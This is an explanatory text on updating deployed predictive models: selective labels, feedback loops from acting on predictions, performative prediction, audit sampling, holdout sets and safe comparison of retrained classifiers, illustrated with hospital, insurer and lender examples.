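Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a reversal like the one in the tip-off example. They studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients at an American hospital. In 2,437 visits, doctors sent the patient for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

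The team trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would have a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among these patients, the models had an AUROC between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the team compared the models' scores with serious cardiovascular events over the next 30 days, and the AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients ranked as higher-risk tended to have fewer events than those ranked as lower-risk.

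The proposed explanation is that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with a normal ECG can therefore have a high rate of disease, even though a normal ECG is still reassuring for everyone else.

A simulation supports this. When 70% of the disease was invisible to the model and testing was highly selective, the AUROC among untested patients was 0.378. Weighting by the chance of testing given the ECG signal did not change it, but weighting by the true chance, which also depends on the doctor's other information, raised it to 0.638. So did training only on the kind of disease that the signal reveals. Neither selective testing nor invisible disease caused a reversal without the other.

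The team also trained models on patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had angiography, which shows the arteries. On the American hospital's untested patients, models trained to recognise different types of heart attack had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained to recognise unstable angina, in which the heart gets too little blood but blood tests show no muscle damage, had an AUROC of 0.310. Unstable angina can occur with a normal ECG.

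Selective testing may not explain all of that last result. In the Chongqing data, the patient counts for unstable angina and the two standard types of heart attack add up to the total for all three, so nobody seems to have had two of these diagnoses. Heart-attack patients therefore served as examples of people without unstable angina, and the model may have learned to give their ECGs low scores. It also ranked the American hospital's catheterised patients worse than chance for 30-day events, with an AUROC of 0.402. The main comparison also has a weakness, because it uses operations as the outcome for tested patients and later events for untested ones. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a later event does not prove that doctors missed a blocked artery.

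In the simulation, the doctor's extra information was needed only to calculate the training weights, and the finished model used the ECG signal alone. The insurer could do something similar if its investigators recorded why they opened each claim. Each of the 50 tip-off claims would then count once, and each of the ten opened at random would count 995 times. The estimated fraud rate for ordinary-looking claims would fall from 75% to 0.45%, correctly placing it below the 10% rate for odd-looking ones. But with only ten random claims, a single fraud among them would have raised the estimate to 10.4%.

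## What happens when acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

People often use predictions to change outcomes, whereas selective labels only hide them. If a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the log correctly records that the patient stayed well. A model trained on that record may learn to predict low risk for similar patients.

### An alert that switches itself off

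In this invented example, a hospital admits 1,000 patients of a certain kind every quarter, and 40% of them would deteriorate without treatment. A model alerts the doctors to any patient with a score of at least 30%. The doctors treat all of these patients and no others, and treatment halves the risk of deterioration. At the end of each quarter, the hospital retrains the model on that quarter's records.

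| Quarter | Score | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

The first model was trained on untreated patients, so it predicts a 40% risk of deterioration. During the first quarter, treatment lowers the risk to 20%, and the second model, trained on that quarter's data, predicts 20%. The alerts stop, so treatment ends and the risk returns to 40%. The next retrain turns the alerts back on. Each model fits its training data perfectly, yet retraining causes an average of 100 more deteriorations a quarter than keeping the first model.

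Keeping all the past data does not solve the problem. If the hospital starts with one quarter's data on untreated patients and adds each new quarter to the training set, the score falls first to 30%, which still triggers the alert, and then to 27%, which does not. After that, the score alternates between 30% and slightly less, so the hospital still treats these patients only every other quarter.

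### Scores that predict their own effect

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analysed this process with a causal model. The causal model has three kinds of input: those nobody can change, such as age; those a doctor can change, such as a prescription; and those nobody records. In each period, a predictive model computes a score from the inputs at the start, doctors respond by changing some inputs, and the outcome follows. Engineers then train the next predictive model on the starting inputs and the final outcomes.

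A retrained model estimates patients' risk after doctors have responded to the previous model's scores. Suppose a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and the first model reflects this. Doctors take high-risk patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. Their starting records still list the drug, so the next model underestimates its danger.

For a patient with given inputs, each new score depends on the last:

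new score = h(old score).

A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the risk, so h falls as the score rises. Retraining therefore leaves exactly one score unchanged. Whether repeated retraining reaches that score depends on how strongly doctors respond.

Suppose that doctors in the invented hospital treat patients in proportion to their scores, so that

risk = 40% − k × score.

If k is 0.5, successive scores are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, eventually settling at 26.7%. If k is 1, they alternate between 40% and 0%. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that if the slope of h at the self-reproducing score is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle unless they start at that score, and they tend towards alternating between two values. They also prove that the scores settle if small changes in the score lead to small enough changes in treatment and risk. The theorem assumes a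 smooth response, so it doesn't cover the hard 30% threshold, though scores alternate between two values in that case too. It also assumes no drift and that each model learns perfectly from the latest period alone.

A score that settles is accurate but may still be bad for patients. When the score settles at 26.7%, it correctly predicts the share of patients who will deteriorate after doctors act on it. But if doctors had kept giving the treatment that the original 40% score prompted, only 20% would have deteriorated. Liley and colleagues also give an example in which the settled scores do not minimise bad outcomes for a given treatment budget.

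### A stable model need not be the best one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject its usual name. In the paper, the distribution of cases and outcomes depends on which model is in use. The paper describes repeated risk minimisation, in which an organisation releases a model, collects data from the resulting distribution, chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, and repeats. A model is stable if retraining on the data collected after its release returns the same model.

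They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so a value of 0.5 at least halves the distance each time. If the data shift too much in response to the model, or the loss lacks one of these properties (as it generally does for neural networks), retraining may never converge.

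Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show why a stable model may not be the best one. The coin has a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the prediction also influences the coin, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 and shows the case X = 1. (The other case is its mirror image.)

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Average squared error |
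|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before release | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The best model, meaning only the one with the lowest prediction error, overstates the chance of heads. This makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A hospital would not want a model that reduced its error by making deaths more predictable.

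Finding the best model is also harder than finding a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation can check whether a model is stable using only the data that model produces. To check whether it is the best, the organisation would have to know what data every other possible model would produce. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best one when the loss has the right shape and the data respond only weakly to the model.

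Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining reaches a stable model for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier retrains as well as the latest one. This would not help the invented hospital, because with a hard threshold, retraining on the outcomes that follow from any score produces a different score.

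### How much damage does one retrain do?

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using real records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. No hospital acted on these models, so the researchers changed the recorded outcomes to represent what might have happened if one had.

In the retraining test, the researchers divided intensive-care records from a Boston hospital into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict deaths in the next, with the alert threshold set to catch 90% of deaths. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the outcome to survival, as if an alert had saved those patients. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

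When the model prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted, one retrain lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors who trigger no alert, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance then roughly stabilised. Average specificity across all the retrains was 0.60 when the model had no effect on patients, 0.48 when it prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, and 0.41 when it prevented half.

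In the published version of the study, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retrain, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because of a reassuring score. These patients' records look safe, so catching 90% of deaths may have required a threshold low enough to flag some of them, along with many survivors. Vaid and colleagues also kept the earlier changes in place when they evaluated each model, so the figures may combine real damage with distorted measurement.

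One model can also affect the training data of another. In a second test, a model predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death, and the team then trained a new model to predict death. When acting on the kidney model's predictions prevented 5% of the injuries it predicted, only 18 of 1,074 deaths were missing from the new model's training data. Even so, the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63, though its AUROC barely changed.

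Vaid says in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that the findings apply equally outside health care. The mechanism probably applies in other fields, but the size of the effect depends on how often people act on a prediction and how well the action works.

A Toronto hospital has used an early-warning system called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict deterioration on its medical wards. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, includes observations of how clinicians there responded to 100 consecutive alerts, based on surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians described 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with.

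The retraining part is a simulation informed by these observations. The team tried several rates at which an alert might prevent a bad outcome and judged 10% closest to what they had seen. For CHARTwatch, each retrain changed the area under the curve by less than 2%, but the changes added up.

This is much milder than what Vaid and colleagues found, which was a drop of almost 10% at half that rate of prevention. The two simulations differ in patients, models and label changes, so the rate of prevention alone does not determine the damage. An organisation would have to estimate the effect for its own system. Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers simulate their updating method at every site before using it there.

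### Apparent drift

Successful treatment can make a model look worse even if nobody retrains it. Suppose the invented hospital has 10,000 patients. The model raises an alert for 1,000 of them, of whom 400 would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment prevents deterioration in 200 of those 400. Among the 9,000 patients without an alert, 200 deteriorate.

| Measure | Without the effect of treatment | As the log shows it |
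|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts followed by deterioration | 40% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations with an alert | 67% | 50% |
| Share of patients without an alert who stay well | 98% | 98% |

The model identifies the same patients as before, but its alerts appear to be right only half as often. An engineer could easily mistake this for drift and retrain the model, which would set off the cycle described above. The hospital might even withdraw the model because its success made it look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 review, calls this a negative feedback loop. Distinguishing it from real drift is still an unsolved problem, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

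Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the effect of acting on predictions, using models whose true performance never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed share of deteriorations that had an alert was about 40% too low, and the observed share of alerts that were correct was about 65% too low.

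They propose a correction. Let C be the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model causes, and A the share of patients with an alert. Then

true share of correct alerts = observed share − C/A.

In the example, the model prevents 200 deteriorations among 10,000 patients, so C is −2%. Alerts cover 10% of patients, so the corrected share is 20% + 2%/10%, which is 40%.

The hospital cannot observe C directly. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment and the change in the share of patients who receive it. Here, treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points and the share treated rises from zero to 10%, so the estimate of C is −2%. In their simulations, this method produced estimates close to the model's true performance, but it has not yet been tested in a working hospital. It requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, a yes-or-no outcome and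 one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through alerts.

### Harmful predictions that come true

A model can also look accurate because it harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped, and their deaths then match the model's predictions.

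Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's measured performance. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and AUROC rises because the gap between the groups has widened. If the hospital retrained on the new data, the next model would predict even worse survival for fast-growing tumours, which would appear to justify the policy.

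Whether a change in AUROC is a sign of harm or benefit therefore depends on which patients the hospital treated before and which it treats now. A rise is a sign of harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good prospects, while a fall is a sign of benefit if it used to treat nobody and now treats those at high risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these rules for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated all patients alike, and the mix of patients stays the same.

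Under similar assumptions, they show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for making decisions. A score of 40% can match the frequency of bad outcomes in both periods only if that frequency stayed at 40%, so acting on the score changed nothing. Poor calibration is not good either, so a hospital has to measure whether patients do better with the model, as well as whether its predictions come true.

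The insurer could create a similar problem with its low-scoring claims. Suppose reviewers ask these claimants for many extra documents, and some honest people give up. If the log records their withdrawn claims as invalid, the classifier appears to have been right about them. The insurer should record "withdrawn" as a separate outcome.

### People who adapt to the classifier

The insurer's decision can change what claimants do next, although it can't change whether somebody stole a bicycle last week. Suppose 10,000 claims a quarter include a photograph of a receipt, and 98% of them are valid. The classifier gives such claims high scores. Fraudsters notice, and 800 of them start to attach forged receipts. Now there are 10,800 such claims, of which 1,000 are invalid, so the classifier has caused concept drift by reducing the share of valid claims from 98% to 91%.

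If the insurer detects the forgeries, it can retrain the classifier to rely less on receipts, but the fraudsters may then find another weakness. If the insurer pays the forged claims and logs them as valid, retraining won't correct the classifier's reliance on receipts.

Perdomo and colleagues model people who change their inputs to get a better score. In their example, loan applicants want to lower their predicted risk of default, but changing an input costs them money or effort. Each applicant's best choice is

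new input = old input − εθ,

where θ is the weight that the model gives the input, and ε is larger when the input is cheap to change. Retraining converges to a stable model if ε is small enough. The insurer can't control how hard fraudsters try, but it can choose inputs that are expensive to fake, such as a shop's own confirmation of the sale.

In the model, applicants change their inputs without changing whether they will repay, but some changes also affect repayment. For example, an applicant who pays off a credit card to raise their credit score may become a safer borrower.

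Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study applicants who make real improvements, such as students who prepare better for college admission. The decision-maker retrains on a few human labels and many labels from its own model. In their example, two of the four applicants in the initial training set are qualified. Four new applicants prepare to meet the model's criteria, and three become qualified, but the model labels all four qualified. Adding these four and two human-labelled applicants, one qualified and one not, gives a training set with seven positive labels out of ten, so the next model is more likely to label applicants qualified.

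One proof shows that, under certain assumptions, when applicants adapt to a model retrained partly on its own labels, the acceptance rate rises with every retrain, and the model eventually accepts everybody if the share of human labels is small enough. In several of the datasets tested, one human label for every 20 model-made ones was too few to prevent this. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall at the same time, because a model that accepts more people gives them less reason to improve. The proof assumes that each model fits its training data perfectly and that applicants respond to the previous model, since they need time to prepare. It also assumes that applicants know more about the model than real applicants do.

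### Recording and modelling the intervention

Every remedy that corrects for treatment requires a record of it. For each case, the log should record whether anyone saw the score, what they did because of it and when. Vaid and colleagues also recommend this, because most other remedies depend on it. The log has to separate actions prompted by the model from those people would have taken anyway, which they may find hard to judge about their own decisions.

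The simplest way to use this record is to give the next model an extra input showing whether a patient received treatment. Ansari and colleagues explain that this can backfire because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. If 20% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients deteriorate, the model may learn that treatment doubles the risk, even if it halved the risk for everyone who received it. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, this kind of input mostly restored one measure of performance but did not restore specificity.

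Modelling the untreated risk is a better solution if the treatment's effect is known. Suppose the hypothetical hospital observes a risk of 20% among treated patients. If a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, the untreated risk is 20%/0.5, or 40%, and the alerts continue. But a modest error, such as believing that the treatment cuts the risk by only 30%, would give an estimated untreated risk of 20%/0.7, or 29%, and the alerts would stop.

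Excluding the affected cases avoids having to estimate the treatment's effect, but it distorts the data in other ways. If doctors treat every patient who triggers an alert, excluding treated patients removes that whole group from the data. If doctors treat only some of them, the patients who remain are probably the ones who looked healthier.

Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower exclusion, which removes only patients who had an alert and then stayed well, and report that it may help. But suppose 1,000 patients trigger alerts, 400 would deteriorate without help, and the alerts prevent deterioration in 40 of them. This rule removes 640 patients, only 40 of whom stayed well because of the alert. The other 600 were false alarms, which the next model needs as training examples. All the alerted patients left in the data deteriorated, so that model would greatly overestimate the risk for similar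 patients, even if it ranked patients well by risk.

Another option is to keep using the original score and use the new one alongside it. In the invented hospital, doctors would still treat patients because of the 40% score, and the new score of 20% would show the risk that remains after treatment. Liley and colleagues analyse this method in a part of their preprint that was not peer reviewed. The method keeps the treatment in place, but it can require more and more treatment, regardless of cost, until everybody has about the same risk.

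### Leaving some people without a score

The most direct way to learn the risk without the model's influence is to leave a random sample of cases unscored. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) call this sample a holdout set in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, and engineers train the next model on it alone. Doctors still treat patients in the holdout set as they would without the model, so the method measures the risk under ordinary care, which may include some treatment.

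A larger holdout set gives a better model but leaves more people without its help. If the invented hospital holds out 100 of its 1,000 high-risk patients, about 40 of them will deteriorate, 20 more than if they had triggered alerts. The hospital can then estimate the untreated risk as roughly 30% to 50%, just enough to justify the alerts. If it holds out 25 patients, only five more will deteriorate, but the estimate could range from about 21% to 59%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give methods for finding the holdout size with the lowest total cost and demonstrate them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

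Whether this is ethical depends partly on the alternative. The 20 extra deteriorations are far fewer than the 100 a quarter that naive retraining causes on average. But if the hospital left its model alone, there would be no extra deteriorations until drift made the model inaccurate. The harm also falls on particular patients, while mainly later ones benefit. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a model, it becomes part of standard care, and withholding its output may put patients at risk.

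A holdout set is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether acting on the score helps, or when staff can't respond to every alert. A hospital group that introduces a model one site at a time can use the sites that don't have it yet as a comparison, although their patients may differ. If the treatment is known to save lives, the hospital should first try to estimate the untreated risk from trials and older records.

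An insurer usually has more freedom. If it predicts which homes are likely to have burst pipes and sends their owners advice, it could leave a random 5% of those homes off the mailing list. Some of them might have floods that a letter would have prevented, so the insurer would still have to decide whether what it learns justifies the damage.

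## How is a retrained model checked before it replaces the old one?

The insurer has trained a candidate model and wants to know whether it would handle next quarter's claims better than the current one. The case log isn't enough to tell, because nobody judged the 80,000 claims that the current model paid automatically, and the reviewers who judged the rest could see that model's answers. The insurer needs labels that neither model has influenced.

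### Audit samples

An audit sample provides such labels. The insurer draws automatically handled cases at random and has people judge them without seeing the classifier's answer. Suppose it draws 1,000 of the 80,000 payments, and the auditors find that 50 of the claims were invalid. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0069.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The insurer therefore made an estimated 4,000 wrong payments in the quarter, with a 95% interval of about 2,900 to 5,100.

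The interval is narrow enough to exclude the 2% error rate implied by an average score of 0.98, so the classifier is overconfident. The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many claims the auditors judge, so an insurer with ten times as many payments could learn as much from a sample of the same size. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

At $10 each, 1,000 audits cost $10,000. Auditing claims before they are paid also stops 50 wrong payments of $100 each, which recovers half the cost, but 950 people with valid claims wait longer for their money.

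Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 1% of valid claims, about ten of the 50 claims they rejected were valid. A second auditor should therefore judge those 50 again, along with some of the 950 that passed, to find invalid claims the first auditor missed. Some invalid claims look valid in the file, for example because a receipt was forged well. To estimate how common these are, the insurer could investigate a smaller random sample in depth, for example by phoning the shops.

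### Combining audited and reviewed claims

Each audited claim represents 80,000/1,000 = 80 automatic payments, while each reviewed claim represents only itself. If the 3,000 overrides were the only errors among the reviewed claims, the old model would have made 3,000 + 80 × 50 = 7,000 errors, an accuracy of 93%. To estimate how many errors reviewers missed, the insurer can also audit a random 500 of the 17,000 claims on which they accepted the proposed label. Each of these represents 34 claims, so if 18 are wrong, reviewers missed about 600 errors and the model's accuracy is 92.4%.

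Each case's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, as in the correction for selective labels. Automatic payments can be weighted this way because the audit raises their chance of selection from zero to 1 in 80.

Large weights make estimates less stable. With the 20,000 reviewed claims at a weight of 1 and the 1,000 audited payments at 80, a standard formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample size of

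(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100,000² / (20,000 + 1,000 × 80²) ≈ 1,560.

The 21,000 claims provide about as much information about the average claim as 1,560 equally weighted claims would. A single mistake by an auditor can also count 80 times. When training the candidate, an engineer can cap the weights, for example at 20, because choosing claims by score does not change how their inputs relate to their labels, but estimating the error rate requires the full weights.

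### Sampling for rare errors

A simple random sample is a poor check on rare kinds of claim because it includes few of them. Suppose 800 of the automatic payments are for electric scooters, a new product, and 10% of those payments are wrong. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten scooter claims, and there is a 35% chance that none of the ten would be wrong.

With stratified sampling, the insurer divides the payments into groups and draws a separate random sample from each.

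| Group | Automatic payments | Audited | Weight | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric scooters | 800 | 200 | 4 | 20 |
| Everything else | 79,200 | 800 | 99 | 40 |

The estimated total is 4 × 20 + 99 × 40 = 4,040 wrong payments. The insurer now knows the error rate for scooters to within about four percentage points, while the margin on the overall rate grows only from 1.4 to 1.5 points. The insurer could also group claims by amount, score or anything else it knows before the audit. Large claims are an obvious choice, since a few wrong payments of $2,000 can cost more than many of $50.

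### When only a different decision reveals the label

An auditor can judge a paid claim from its file, but a lender has to lend to some refused applicants to get their missing labels. The lender should choose these applicants at random so that unrecorded facts can't affect the choice.

Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, so lending is profitable if fewer than one borrower in seven defaults. Each year, 10,000 applicants score below its threshold and would normally be refused. As an experiment, it lends to a random 5% of the 2,000 who scored just below the threshold and a random 1% of the other 8,000.

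| Applicants normally refused | Loans made | Defaults | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100 | 10 | $3,000 profit |
| All others | 80 | 28 | $11,600 loss |

The experiment costs $8,600. It suggests that the threshold is too strict, because at a 10% default rate, lending to all 2,000 people just below it would earn $60,000 a year. But the interval for that rate runs from about 4% to 16%, and lending stops being profitable at 14%, so the lender might repeat the experiment before changing its policy.

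Giving the riskiest applicants a small chance of approval is expensive, but otherwise the lender would never notice if they became safer. The lender can limit its losses by keeping these loans small. Defaults also harm borrowers, so a lender should not offer loans at random to people who clearly can't afford them. Random exploration is even harder to justify where a wrong decision could harm somebody's health, as with the holdout sets that leave some patients without a score.

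### What to record with each label

An engineer can use these labels properly only if the log shows where each one came from.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Auditor 12 | Distinguishes people's judgements from labels made by rules, software agents or the classifier |
| Model version | Version 7 | Lets engineers find every label that a faulty model may have influenced |
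| Suggestion visible | No | Shows whether the label can serve as an independent check |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 80 | Gives the weight |

The label should be blank for an automatic payment that nobody audited. If a software agent closed the claim after reading the classifier's proposal, the log should list the agent as the source and record that the proposal was visible to it.

The software has to record the chance of selection when it makes the draw. If the insurer later raises its threshold to 0.95, every claim that scores 0.92 goes to a reviewer, and nobody looking at an old claim with that score could tell that its chance of a human label had been 1 in 80. Overlapping samples also need care. If the insurer audits one payment in 80 overall and, separately, one scooter claim in four, a scooter claim's chance of selection is

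1 − (79/80 × 3/4) = 0.26,

so its weight is about 3.9.

### A test set that stays out of training

The insurer must permanently keep some of the audited claims out of training so that it can test the candidate model on claims the model wasn't trained on. It could randomly assign half of each quarter's audited claims to a test set. It should keep all claims from one policyholder on the same side of the split, because two claims for the same burst pipe may be nearly identical.

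A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose engineers test 20 equally good candidates on the same 1,000 claims and keep the one that scores highest. If each has a true accuracy of 93%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the results were independent, the winner would score 1.5 points above its true accuracy on average. The actual gap is smaller because similar models fail on many of the same claims, but it could still exceed the improvement the engineers hope to find. To avoid this, they can choose a candidate on one set of claims and confirm the choice on another set that they use only once.

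An old test set may no longer resemble current claims, and a new one may be easier or harder than the last. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) therefore used two kinds of test when they simulated repeated retraining on medical records in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They tested each model on the next batch of patients, which shows the performance a hospital would see, and on a fixed group of patients held out from all training. If performance falls on the next batch but not on the fixed group, the new patients are probably different or harder to predict.

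The insurer can do both by keeping a fixed set for comparing versions and a rolling set of about 2,000 audited claims from the last four quarters. Each quarter it adds 500 claims to the rolling set and moves the oldest 500 into training. When the terms change, the insurer has to relabel the affected claims in both sets. Otherwise, a candidate that correctly applies the new bicycle clause would be scored as wrong on those claims.

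### Comparing the two models on the same claims

The old model and the retrained model should score the same recent claims, which neither was trained on. Comparing the retrained model's results from this quarter with the old model's from last quarter would not separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of any change in the claims.

Labels from reviewers who saw the incumbent's proposals are biased against the candidate. The incumbent made about 600 errors that reviewers let through, and the log records those wrong answers as correct. On those claims, a candidate that got all 600 right would be scored as wrong every time, while the incumbent would be scored as right. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if bias in the choice of labelled cases is large enough to reverse which model looks better, collecting more labels only makes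 the wrong choice more certain. The same is true of bias in the labels themselves.

Zhang and colleagues study image classifiers that can switch between several prediction methods, and they use each label to compare all the methods at once. A label is useful for this only if the methods' predictions differ. In one test, always using a new method lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. The team labelled the three images in each batch on which the two methods' predictions differed most, and used the new method only if it made fewer errors on them. This raised accuracy by 2.3 points, more than labelling three random images did.

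For the insurer, the important disagreements are about which claims to pay without review.

| Incumbent | Candidate | Claims | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | 76,000 | No effect on the comparison |
| Pays | Sends to a reviewer | 4,000 | 20% |
| Sends to a reviewer | Pays | 5,000 | 6% |
| Sends to a reviewer | Sends to a reviewer | 15,000 | No effect on the comparison |

If reviewers are always right, reviewing the 4,000 claims would cost $40,000 and prevent 800 wrong payments worth $80,000. Paying the 5,000 claims would save $50,000 in reviews but add 300 wrong payments worth $30,000. The candidate would therefore save $60,000 a quarter.

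The 20% figure is the least certain number in this calculation because the general audit sample includes only about 50 of those 4,000 claims. If ten of those 50 are invalid, the interval is 9% to 31%, which extends below the 10% needed to make reviewing claims worthwhile. Auditing another 200 claims from this group for $2,000 would narrow the interval to about 15% to 25%.

The insurer should also compare the models by type of claim, group of customers and kind of error. A candidate could lower the overall error rate from 5% to 4.5% while raising it from 10% to 16% on scooter claims. It might also misread fewer amounts but miss more policy exclusions, an error reviewers are less likely to catch. If the insurer tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, however, it should expect about one to look different by chance even if nothing has changed. It should therefore choose the groups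 and the largest acceptable decline before seeing the results.

### When a better model makes new errors

Two models can have similar accuracy and still disagree about individual cases. Bilionis and colleagues measured these disagreements in records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. They divided the patients into six batches by date and retrained the model as each batch arrived.

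From one retrain to the next, predictions changed for up to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset and group. At a rate of 3%, the insurer's model would propose a different label for 3,000 claims a quarter. A changed prediction may be a correction, so the rate does not measure harm. But a patient whose risk label keeps changing while their condition stays the same has reason to distrust the label.

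Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children compared with 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The sample was so small that the income gap amounts to only a few patients. Bilionis and colleagues found that such differences did not always appear in overall accuracy measures.

Models retrained on all past data still did better than models that never changed, with an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65 compared with 0.59 to 0.62. They were also the most stable, whereas models trained only on the latest batch were no more stable than those that never changed. None of the models predicted well, and no patient received advice from them, so the study can't show how instability affects care.

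The team also let the model withhold predictions for patients unlike those in its training data. It gave no prediction in more than a tenth of the weeks for 8.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households. Similarly, an insurer that sends unfamiliar claims to reviewers could make some groups of customers wait longer, so it should compare response times as well as accuracy across groups.

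Software engineers call a new version backward compatible if everything that worked with the old one still works. For classifiers, a simple measure of this is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 9,100 | 200 |
| Incumbent wrong | 350 | 350 |

Accuracy rises from 93% to 94.5%, but the candidate gets 200 claims wrong that the incumbent got right. Its backward compatibility, the share of the incumbent's correct answers that it also gets right, is 9,100/9,300, or 97.8%. Reviewers may have stopped checking burst-pipe claims carefully because the incumbent was almost always right on them. If most of the new errors are in those claims, reviewers may let them through.

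*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* reports that updates can introduce new errors even if the data have not changed, because training is partly random. Training on large datasets with many wrong labels often reduced compatibility with the old model even when it raised accuracy, and the new errors followed the pattern of the wrong labels. This is a particular concern for a classifier that learns from its predecessor's log, where wrong labels cluster in certain kinds of case. The study's open-source library includes training methods that account for compatibility.

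People need time to learn when a new model is wrong. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues in which an update sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model until they adjusted to its new behaviour. Hatherley adds that a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update may get two different diagnoses with no way to tell why, and the newer one is not necessarily right.

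The insurer could warn reviewers, with examples, about the kinds of claim the candidate handles worse. It could also add a temporary exception rule that sends burst-pipe claims to reviewers. Refusing every candidate that makes new errors would be a mistake, because in this example the insurer would also keep 350 old errors.

### Silent running, limited release and rollback

Tests on past claims can miss faults in the live system. In silent running, or shadow scoring, the retrained model scores live claims while the old model still decides them. Engineers can use this to check whether the inputs arrive in time and whether the live system gives a claim the same score as the test system did. If a model scored well in testing but half of its photographs arrive too late in practice, engineers will find out before any customer is affected. They can also use silent running to test whether an exception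 rule can be removed.

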